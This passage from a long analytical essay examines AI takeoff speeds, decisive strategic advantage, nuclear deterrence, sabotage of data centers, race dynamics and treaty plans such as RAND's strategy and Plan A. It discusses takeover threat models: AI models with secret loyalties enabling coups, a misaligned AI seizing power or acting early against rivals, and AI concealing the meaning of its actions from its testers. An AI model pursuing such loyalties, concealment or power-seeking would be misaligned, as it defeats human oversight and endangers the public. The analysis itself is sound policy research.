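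A secret loyalty is much more dangerous once AI is embedded in institutions. Suppose an army has used an honest model for years in its drones and communications, and then replaces it with a better one that secretly serves an executive at the developer. The new model would get every permission the army had come to trust the old one with. It wouldn't need to control the whole army. Davidson and his colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out.

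They recommend that independent auditors look for secret loyalties, that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and that armed forces buy from several suppliers. They also want more than one body to have access to the strongest systems. The June order only partly meets that standard. It lets the government check on the companies, but it gives early access to the executive branch, which commands the army, and gives no comparable access to Congress or the courts.

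A reader of their report added that people who attempt such a coup would have to trust their AI completely, because they couldn't easily use other people to control it. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. If it handed power back to the coup's leaders instead, that would be evidence that alignment had worked, but everybody else would still be under those leaders' control.

### What wide deployment gives to defenders

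Wide use also helps people resist both AI and its owners. People learn how AI fails while it is still weak, and many organizations have a reason to examine it. Sotala notes that how dangerous a skill is depends on the defenses it meets. Anthropic says that Mythos has helped defenders secure critical software, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best defenses against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

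Defenders benefit from early access only if they can act on what they learn in time. If they need one month to find and fix a flaw and another two to install the fix everywhere, they finish in three months. That is before open-weight models reach the same level in cybersecurity, which takes six or seven months, but longer than the two months between the Mythos preview and Fable 5. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, and GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox by using flaws revealed this way. A hospital that can't update its equipment for years would gain almost nothing from the head start.

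A world with many AI systems may also get earlier warnings, in the form of failed attempts to seize power. Sotala argues that an AI with rivals can't wait until it is sure to win. For example, an AI might have a 20 percent chance of seizing power now and a 60 percent chance if it prepares for another year. If a rival AI has a 75 percent chance of acting first during that year, waiting reduces the chance of success to 15 percent. The AI does better to act now, even though it will probably fail.

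If an AI tried to take over the world and failed, the attempt would alert everyone else, but it might also do terrible harm. Sotala uses "major strategic advantage" to mean enough power to cause a global catastrophe, which he defines as one that kills at least ten million people. An AI could have that much power and still have no realistic chance of ruling the world.

### When would each effect dominate?

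Experience with earlier models protects people if each model is similar enough to the last for old failures to predict new ones, and if organizations have time to respond between upgrades. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in June, September and November. A company that needed six months to review the June version would finish after two more had replaced it. To safely give each new model the old one's permissions at that pace, the company would need either a quick test the model must pass first, or limits on what an agent can do in total rather than per action.

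Even a thorough test could miss a fault that appears only when a model is capable enough to hide it, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that conceals the meaning of its actions. If the most dangerous faults are like this, years of good experience with weaker models would make people trust the decisive system more without making it any safer. Wide deployment would do much more good than harm if most faults are instead like Knight Capital's, which was embarrassing and soon obvious.

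Having several suppliers helps if their models fail in different ways and customers can switch between them quickly. An army that has trained its staff and built its software and procedures around one company's model may need a year to switch, even if other suppliers are available.

Early access is dangerous if the people who have it can finish what they are using it to do before others get similar AI. At the 2026 pace of progress, a model two months ahead can complete tasks 29 percent longer, which would not be enough to overthrow a government. If progress became ten times as fast, a company that hid a model for two months could have AI far ahead of anything its government, its competitors or the press could use.

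## Could a leader overcome nuclear-armed rivals, and would they wait?

A country with far better AI could probably win most wars against a country without it, but a nuclear-armed loser might still be able to destroy the winner's cities. To dominate such a rival, the leader has to be almost certain of preventing retaliation. It also has to reach that point before the rival steals its AI, sabotages its data centers or starts a war.

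### What a leader would have to defeat

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes this ability as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that a first strike is suicidal as long as the other side keeps this ability.

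A leader could try to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can launch them, block the order to launch, or intercept the weapons in flight. Nuclear states have spent decades preparing for all three. They hide some weapons in submarines, move others around on land, and may launch as soon as their sensors detect an attack. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* stresses that an attacker must overcome all these protections at the same time.

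An attack on a rival's nuclear forces could end in disaster even if it missed only a few warheads. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), China has roughly 600 warheads and is heading for about 1,500 by 2035. If all 600 were ready for use and an attack destroyed 98 percent of them, 12 would remain. A missile defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each one would have only a 28 percent chance of stopping all 12. Without any missile defense, the attack would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each warhead to have an even chance of destroying them all. These odds are simplified because they treat each warhead separately, while one overlooked submarine can carry many.

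IAPS doubts that even an early superintelligence could overcome a nuclear-armed rival. States can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might well leave dozens of warheads intact. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that a desperate state could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. But it also notes that the attacker's defenses only have to stop whatever survives the first attack, so an imperfect attack and imperfect defenses may together achieve what neither could alone.

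Deterrence also depends on the attacker caring about losing cities. A misaligned AI might not care, though early on it would still need the data centers and power plants that retaliation would destroy.

### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would overcome all of this. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers developing decades' worth of military technology in a few years.

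Aschenbrenner's evidence for the value of such a lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

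Technology may not fully explain the coalition's success. The ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, and American Marines with older tanks also suffered few losses. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's weapons were so deadly partly because Iraqi troops had prepared their positions badly. A more skillful army might have lost less badly to the same weapons. More importantly, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is good evidence about conventional battles but weak evidence about whether a leader could prevent a second strike.

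Like Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner expects faster progress to shorten the lead required. If a century of military progress took ten years, he thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive. At that pace, China's present lag of three to seven months would equal two and a half to six years of military progress at the normal rate. For a seven-month lead to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 34 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, perhaps through hacking alone.

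On nuclear weapons, he expects better sensors to find hidden submarines and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders stopped 99 percent of some 300 missiles. That example weakens his case, because at the same rate about three nuclear missiles would have got through. Thousands of interceptors per missile would be a much better defense, but a rival could see the factories going up and would have time to respond.

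But the rival might not have time to build new forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of America's first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If military technology advanced ten times as fast, those 11 years would bring 110 years of progress, and the submarine might be obsolete before it was finished. The rival would have to rely on quicker measures, such as dispersing the weapons it already has.

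Some of those measures are dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that states will be more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed if they doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. A leader could therefore make nuclear war more likely merely by seeming close to overcoming deterrence.

### A rival that is only slightly behind

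AI that could defeat today's armies might not defeat armies that also have advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the example of a country at capability level 30, which might dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. This is the military version of Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI matters nearly as much as a better one.

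Force may also depend on having large numbers of drones and other important weapons, a view they take from Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Progress in robotics has been slow, so a country with brilliant designs might not be able to build enough weapons quickly. A classic model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester shows how much numbers can matter. If every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon, a side's fighting strength is

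quality × number²

A rival with three times as many drones is then an even match for a leader whose drones are nine times as good. The Gulf War shows that quality can still win if the gap is large enough. But China's strength in manufacturing would make it a very different opponent from Iraq.

The follower can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, but stopping a top-priority operation by a major state requires level 5. They don't think a company could close that gap in a few months.

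They accept that an intelligence explosion could quickly create a large gap between the leader and its rivals. But they argue that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the leading AI, in which case no state would have the decisive advantage. That is a good reason for the leader not to want an explosion, but it wouldn't reassure rivals, who could be dominated by an AI instead of a foreign government.

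Wide deployment before takeoff strengthens the rest of their case. A rival that has used AI for years has engineers who can run a stolen model, factories that can build what the model designs, and AI that can check its own defenses for weaknesses.

### Why rivals might act first

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. This argument depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if China's government understands it, it has a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds, perhaps with a limited attack on data centers or chip factories.

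The United States might be able to race without much risk of war if China did not grasp what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought it could win. If China did not grasp the stakes, it would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race either. Keeping the project secret would be difficult because anyone watching its energy use, suppliers and staff could probably detect something so large. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the technology has a stronger motive to attack.

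The paper argues that people who believe superintelligence would give someone a decisive advantage should also expect a war to prevent it. It does not claim that this belief is correct.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a first strike costs I to attempt. With probability π it succeeds and wins a prize V, and otherwise it brings destruction D. If waiting is worth zero, striking makes sense only when

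V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Let D be 100 and I be 1. The prize must be worth more than 910 if the strike has a 10 percent chance of success, but a prize of 13 is enough if the chance is 90 percent. A reliable second-strike capability keeps the chance of success, π, low, so both sides can safely wait.

The paper's model of an AI race assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, and that the loser also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. Waiting is therefore unsafe in the model, mostly because of the first assumption. If the loser's nuclear weapons still deter the winner, the loser can wait about as safely as it can today.

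States have attacked one another's weapons programs. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered it in 1969, after China had the bomb, but both held back. A rival of a nuclear-armed AI leader would therefore be more likely to begin with theft and covert sabotage than with missiles.

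### Is it rational to race?

Supporters of racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Critics assign different values to the outcomes.

| Outcome for one state | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
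| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Katzke and Futerman's illustrative values, a state should hold back from racing if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They call this a trust dilemma because each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

The values Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign to the outcomes do not justify restraint on their own, because racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. They therefore also argue that racing provokes the rival. For example, if the rival has a 30 percent chance of racing when the first state holds back and an 80 percent chance when the first state races, holding back is worth 2.1 and racing only 1.4. But if the rival has a 60 percent chance of racing even when the first state holds back, holding back is worth only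 1.2, which is less than racing.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be extremely unstable because either side could break out of it too easily. Much therefore depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on the motive to interfere. They expect states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that tries. States would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and physically attack data centers only as a last resort. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

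The threat must be credible and the rival must know what would trigger it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the arrangement would be stable only if states could see into one another's projects and disrupt them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI can improve in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack.

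Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without people is a usable red line. They add that vague lines can deter too. For example, the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks it would answer with force, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

Events in 2026 show that their line would be hard to monitor. Claude took over a growing share of Anthropic's research without crossing an obvious threshold, and even METR's evaluators, who saw internal data, could only roughly estimate the speedup. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time for warnings and talks. If it took weeks, a rival would have to act earlier and on worse evidence.

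#### Would sabotage work?

Physical attacks on data centers can have lasting effects. Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September 2026, months after Iran struck them, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon gave no date for recovery and that the Emirates were considering building underground.

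But these facilities were close to Iran and outside American territory. An attack on data centers in Virginia or Texas would be far harder and far more likely to start a major war. It would also have to be very large, because the United States has so much computing power. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year, destroying half of it sets it back about nine months. Reducing the American total to China's would mean destroying 86 percent of it. A smaller attack might be enough if the leading project depended on a few sites. But it would leave the project's ideas intact, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow AI progress rather than stop it for good.

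They are also skeptical about cyberattacks, which have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage even in wars between countries that are good at them. AI may change that, though it will help defenders too.

Researchers at RAND raised a different objection. If a state ignores a threat and suffers an attack, it loses about as much as if it had stopped its project, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This seems right, but they describe a way to delay a determined rival, not to deter it.

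#### Would it lead to war?

Sabotage could escalate even if it worked. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this danger comes from the race itself and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would reduce it.

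Their answer is strongest while AI projects remain vulnerable to mild sabotage. If companies become secure enough to stop spies and hackers, missiles may be the only threat left. Barnett and Scher think the arrangement would work only if security were strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in. Anthropic is trying to strengthen its security, and delayed its next model partly to protect its weights better.

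Writing later for IAPS, Delaney assumed that the United States leads and put a 70 percent chance on China expecting American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and another 60 percent that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. These are personal judgments. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three happening is only about 25 percent.

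### What wide deployment changes

In a gradual takeoff, rivals get years of warning, which they could use to protect their weapons, build their own AI or negotiate. Some influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, according to IAPS. They would be harder to surprise after seeing AI transform factories and armies.

Rivals could also start a war while they still had a chance of winning. In 1914, many German leaders expected Russia to be too strong to fight by about 1917, which made some of them more willing to fight immediately. Katzke and Futerman think a country that pulled ahead slowly would be unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, because its rivals would see the result coming and intervene. If they are right, a slow lead could still cause a war, because the rivals might intervene by force.

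Trade gives rivals something to lose by attacking. If Chinese companies earned much of their income with American AI, or American companies depended on Chinese robots, war would do more damage to both economies. Trade did not prevent the First World War, although Britain and Germany were important trading partners. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that expectations about future trade matter more than its current volume. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after an American embargo had cut off most of its oil. A rival that expects to lose access to AI or chips may see less reason to keep the peace.

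Rival leaders would also have AI to advise them in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states in simulated crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks that had an observable response. Real governments may behave more cautiously, because they have cities to lose. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that leaders who don't recognize an AI's limits may rely on it too much in a crisis. It also warns that nothing yet replaces the procedures the superpowers developed over decades to avoid nuclear war.

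Finally, wide deployment could hide a decisive project. AI companies in 2026 sell the same models they use for research, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stand apart from the economy, which would make a treaty easier to verify. Suppose a company that uses 20 percent of its chips for research and the rest for customers secretly raises the research share to 60 percent. Its research would have three times the computing power, but its buildings would look the same from outside and might use about as much electricity. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

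Military use also makes data centers that serve civilians more tempting targets. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) attributes the attacks partly to the American military's use of the sites. But if hospitals and banks rely on the same site, an attack does much more harm to civilians and is more likely to provoke retaliation. IAPS suggests that people who favor deterrence by sabotage should want AI data centers in remote places, away from other important infrastructure. Isolating them would be difficult once the whole economy depended on them.

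### When weaker states join together

Rivals too weak to resist a leader individually might resist it together. Scholars of international relations call this balancing, and they call joining the stronger side bandwagoning. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East and found balancing much more common. He argued that states balance against threats rather than power alone, so they also consider how close a country is, how well it can attack and what it seems to want. This explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States against the weaker Soviet Union in the Cold War.

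States also join the stronger side for profit, as Randall Schweller argued in 1994. Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was already collapsing, because it hoped to share in Germany's gains. Smaller countries could similarly side with an AI leader in return for cheap access to its systems.

Attempts to balance against a powerful state often fail. William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight cases from more than 2,000 years of history and found no general tendency toward a balance of power. In ancient China, several states formed coalitions against Qin, but Qin broke them up with bribes and separate deals, and it had conquered all of those states by 221 BC.

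Jack Levy and William Thompson found in 2010 that European states often joined forces against a dominant land power, which could invade them, but much less often against the leading sea power, which mostly wanted access to markets. They were more likely to ally with the sea power. This difference may matter for AI, because a leader that sells its services and leaves its neighbors alone would look more like a sea power. It could gain allies while its lead grew, and they might recognize the danger only when it was too late to resist.

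A coalition would also have trouble matching an American lead in computing power. The United States has far more than all other countries combined, and many of those countries are its allies. Wide deployment would give a coalition's members their own models, trained staff and robots, but it wouldn't give them more chips than the leader has.

A nuclear-armed coalition does not have to be stronger than the leader to deter it. Russia is far behind in AI but has about as many warheads as the United States. If an American leader had a 90 percent chance of disarming each of China, Russia and North Korea, and the three outcomes were independent, it would have a 73 percent chance of disarming all three. Disarming them one at a time would warn the others.

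Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on a nuclear ally's promise to retaliate on their behalf. That promise is harder to believe if the leader's defenses can stop most of the ally's missiles, since the ally would be risking its own cities to do limited damage. A leader could therefore gain considerable power over these countries without being able to disarm its nuclear rivals.

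## What each view implies for planning

Most plans for making AI safe depend on a forecast of how the world will look shortly before takeoff. If the forecast is wrong, a good plan can become useless or even harmful.

| Plan | What it needs before takeoff | View that favors it most | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve alignment before the decisive system arrives | Researchers can find the important problems without seeing that system | One project pulls ahead of an unprepared world | A decisive system unlike anything they studied |
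| Learn from failures of deployed AI | Weaker AI is widely used, fails in similar ways and leaves time to respond | AI changes the world first | Faults that stay hidden until a system is strong |
| Help a careful developer stay ahead | The developer has a lead long enough to spend on safety | A technological lead can be decisive | Close rivals, or a leader that stops being careful |
| Agree limits among rivals | Rivals see the danger and can inspect one another | Humans can lose even if nobody wins | Secret projects, or a rival that expects to win |

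### Who will do the safety research?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that the speed of takeoff changes what alignment researchers should do. In a sudden takeoff, he expects the danger never to look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the research and should simply try to solve the technical problem. In a gradual takeoff, he expects many of the same problems to appear earlier, in systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and companies to pay large numbers of researchers to fix them. The people who were already worried should then predict what those researchers will neglect and work on that.

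Extra researchers may add a much smaller share of the total work if takeoff is slow. Suppose that before a sudden takeoff, 500 people working for five years would do all the research, or 2,500 years of work. Ten more people would add 2 percent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff could multiply the total by hundreds. If it multiplied the total by 200, the same ten people would add 0.01 percent. They could still matter, but only by doing work the others would not do, or by doing it early enough for the others to build on.

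Shlegeris once thought only alignment researchers would come up with techniques such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. He later decided that developers would use simple versions anyway, because people used to asking AI questions will naturally ask it to help check another AI. On this view, alignment researchers contribute by working out in advance where such methods would stop working.

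Companies have much less reason to study an agent that behaves well until nobody can stop it than to fix one that deletes customers' files. So even in a gradual takeoff, somebody has to work on the first plan in the table, though on a narrower set of problems.

### Would an early, gradual takeoff be safest?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that many people at the company thought the safest combination was for general AI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the best case its two writers could find for this, so that others could examine it. Neither of them fully accepted it. The argument has four steps:

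1. A gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one. Society has time to respond, and developers can use each generation of AI to help align the next, which works better if the next is only slightly more capable.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be gradual if it comes soon. Only a few companies lead the field, all of them Western and most of them concerned about safety, so they could agree to slow down. There is also less "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could suddenly put to use and so cause a jump in ability.
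3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments can regulate dangers they can see.
4. People can get through such a takeoff safely, for instance by slowing down when a test reveals a dangerous ability and by using AI to do alignment research.

The third step matters because the argument is for giving up time now in return for time later. One reader estimated that a six-month pause would shorten takeoff by about three months, since chips would keep improving while algorithms stood still. On that estimate, the pause is worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is worth more than two ordinary months. Another reader guessed that a month of takeoff is worth ten ordinary months for alignment research, in which case the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of 30.

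A different reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. This reader still favored moving faster and gave two made-up cases. If the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, moving faster cuts the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. If overhang matters and alignment is merely tricky, moving faster raises it from 5 percent to 50. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25 percent with moving faster and 3 percent with not moving faster. Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed jump from 5 to 50. If moving faster raised the 5 percent only to 6, the two policies would be equally good.

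The second step is the weakest. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if general AI takes decades to arrive, AI will already be deeply integrated into the economy, and takeoff will probably be slower. Forethought also judges that the benefits of wider use before takeoff outweigh the risks, partly because AI could improve government decisions.

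Events since 2023 have not helped the second step either. The best Chinese models are now only three to seven months behind the best American ones, so an agreement among Western companies would cover less of the field. AI's share of AI research has also risen much faster than its effect on the economy. If takeoff comes soon, it currently looks more likely to be sudden than gradual.

### How much safety can a lead buy?

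The third plan depends on how far ahead the leader is. Greenblatt (2025) describes one plan in which a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on alignment, and another in which the US government secures a lead of one to three years. He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and about ten years to work with, and at 75 percent if hardly anybody makes an effort.

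If the leader and the follower otherwise progress at the same pace, the leader can do one month of safety work for each month of its lead before the follower catches up. A company three months ahead could move all its researchers to safety for three months, or a fifth of them for 15 months. Both amount to three months of work by the full research staff.

Anthropic's lead in November was about two and a half months on Epoch's index. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, that lead would be long enough to do about two years of ordinary work. But the gain would be much smaller if people still had to check AI's misleading write-ups, as they did in Epoch's research test.

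*AI 2040*, a July 2026 policy scenario from the AI Futures Project, has six authors, who disagree widely about what such a lead can achieve. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports their estimates of the chance that a misaligned AI takes over even if the leading company slows down to work on safety. Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo say about 70 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean about 50 percent, Brendan Halstead about a third and Greenblatt about 20 percent. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt has much more reason to help a careful developer than someone who agrees with Kokotajlo.

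Helping a careful developer is less valuable if rivals stay close behind, because the leader's caution doesn't make the rivals' systems safe. If a lead can become decisive, this help also brings a few people closer to having the power to dominate everyone else.

### Keeping options open

In September 2026, RAND published a strategy called "Freedom of Action" for a government that does not know which view is right. It aims to secure American advantage while ensuring that humanity survives with some control over its future. Clark (2026) summarizes the strategy in *Import AI 473*. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in the subject.

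Under this strategy, the United States would invest in AI safety and in sharing AI's benefits, learn to track advanced AI and computing power at home and abroad, overhaul its security institutions for AI, and help citizens, companies and officials prepare for crises. These measures are meant to keep seven more specific strategies available.

| Strategy | What the United States does | What it most depends on |
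|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Leads in AI and suppresses other countries' programs | A decisive advantage it can keep |
| Co-development | Builds safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | Rivals that accept shared control and inspection |
| Preparedness | Relies on voluntary commitments, phased release and testing | Incidents that society can recover from |
| Moratorium | Seeks a global halt above certain thresholds | Rivals that will stop and allow checks |
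| Deterrence | Halts its own most advanced work and prevents or destroys foreign programs | Foreign programs it can suppress |
| Continuity of society | Builds scattered, self-sufficient settlements | Some people surviving after everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Relies on markets and rapid improvement | Restraint being more dangerous than AI |

RAND treats decisive strategic advantage as one of five open questions. If the United States could gain and keep such an advantage, acting alone might make sense. If AI spreads too widely for that, no country can dictate terms to the others. The other questions are how close the danger is, whether humans and AI can coexist stably, whether countries can agree on restraint, and whether one country can suppress another's program.

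Waiting to choose a plan is valuable only if evidence about which plan is right arrives in time. For example, suppose a government has two plans, one suited to each of two equally likely worlds. Each plan is worth 10 in the world it suits and nothing in the other, so committing to either now is worth 5 on average. Keeping both available reduces the value of the outcome by 2, but lets the government pick the right plan if it gets a clear warning. Waiting is therefore worth 8 if a warning is certain. If the chance of a warning is only 20 percent and the government must otherwise guess, waiting is worth 4, which is less than committing now. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning exceeds 40 percent.

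Freedom of Action suits a gradual takeoff better than a sudden one. Some of the options conflict. If a government prepares for dominance, China may see its offer of co-development as a trick. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on brakes.

### A treaty to make takeoff gradual

The AI Futures Project commits to one path in its proposal, Plan A, which it recommends but does not predict governments will adopt. In the scenario, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

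Under the agreement, owners of large data centers and their suppliers first declare their major chip purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. New training stops while the two countries install devices to verify this. By the end of the year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power, and most of the world has joined.

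Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Developers slow down whenever they need more time to be confident of safety. They publish almost all their research, which lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up. Regulators favor progress from larger training runs over better algorithms, because governments cannot recall a published idea the way they can switch off a data center. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and developers then stop making it more capable for several years while they work on alignment.

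To discourage cheating, China builds its new data centers in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily reach them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other seize them. Like deterrence by sabotage, this arrangement relies on data centers being vulnerable, but here both sides agree to the vulnerability in advance.

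*Plan A by AI 2040* does not expect the winner of an unregulated race to have much of a lead. But it thinks a tiny group could still control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and that this would be enough to take over the world. Under the treaty, it expects many companies to have similar AI, though a reviewer in the paper is only about 70 percent confident of this. Christiano expected ordinary investment to make takeoff gradual, whereas Plan A would use a treaty to do it. In the paper's scenario, the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, eight years before superintelligence.

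Lifland compared this plan with the alternatives, assuming somebody attempts each one starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the group's six writers.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| International slowdown with open research | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
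| Slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in his exact figures, but they imply that shifting ten percentage points of probability from the race to the treaty would raise the overall chance of a great future by about three points. The writers also disagree widely about how much the treaty would help. Greenblatt puts the chance of avoiding takeover in the race at 55 percent and Kokotajlo puts it at 10, while everyone's estimate for the treaty is between 70 and 81. The treaty would therefore add at most 26 points by Greenblatt's estimates and at least 60 by Kokotajlo's.

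#### Would the treaty last?

Mowshowitz collects many objections to the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The most basic is that superintelligence is not near, and he agrees that anyone who believes this should reject the plan. Others doubt that China would accept a permanent second place or that the United States would accept anything less than first. The scenario gives the United States 35 percent of computing power and robots, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. Mowshowitz expects a deal to be hard to find, but he also thinks deals often look impossible until both sides badly need one. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

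One defender of the plan cited the group's estimates of two risks. The group gives a secret project about a 10 percent chance of reaching AI better than top experts before 2040 without being detected, and the treaty about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or seriously weakening by then. If the risk to the treaty is the same every year for ten years, the treaty has a 29 percent chance of failing within the first five.

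The treaty's failure could leave the world worse prepared in one respect. By 2034 in the scenario, the world has computing power equal to 60 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the treaty then failed, developers could use that computing power for a very fast takeoff. Davidson raised this worry, and the threat to destroy the chips is part of the group's answer, but the threat would have to work just when cooperation had broken down.

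An indefinite halt would avoid building up so many chips, and the group thinks it might be better than Plan A. The group still prefers to let AI improve, because it expects a halt to collapse eventually, and by then researchers would have learned less about aligning capable systems. This reasoning is the third step of the safest-path argument, with a treaty providing the slow takeoff.

Since publication, the group has suggested that the United States could start with domestic rules and seek an agreement later. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies spend around half their computing power on AI research, and that cutting that share to about 10 percent would slow the race while leaving more for customers and safety work.

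### Measures that help under most views

RAND wants to preserve American advantage, while the AI Futures Project wants to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage. Both want governments to track AI chips, develop ways to verify agreements and hire people who understand AI. These measures give warning of a sudden takeoff, help governments regulate during a gradual one, and make a treaty possible if rivals want it. They take years to prepare, so a government that waits until it knows which view is right may act too late. Sytsma's finding that early action matters more than forceful action also supports starting early.

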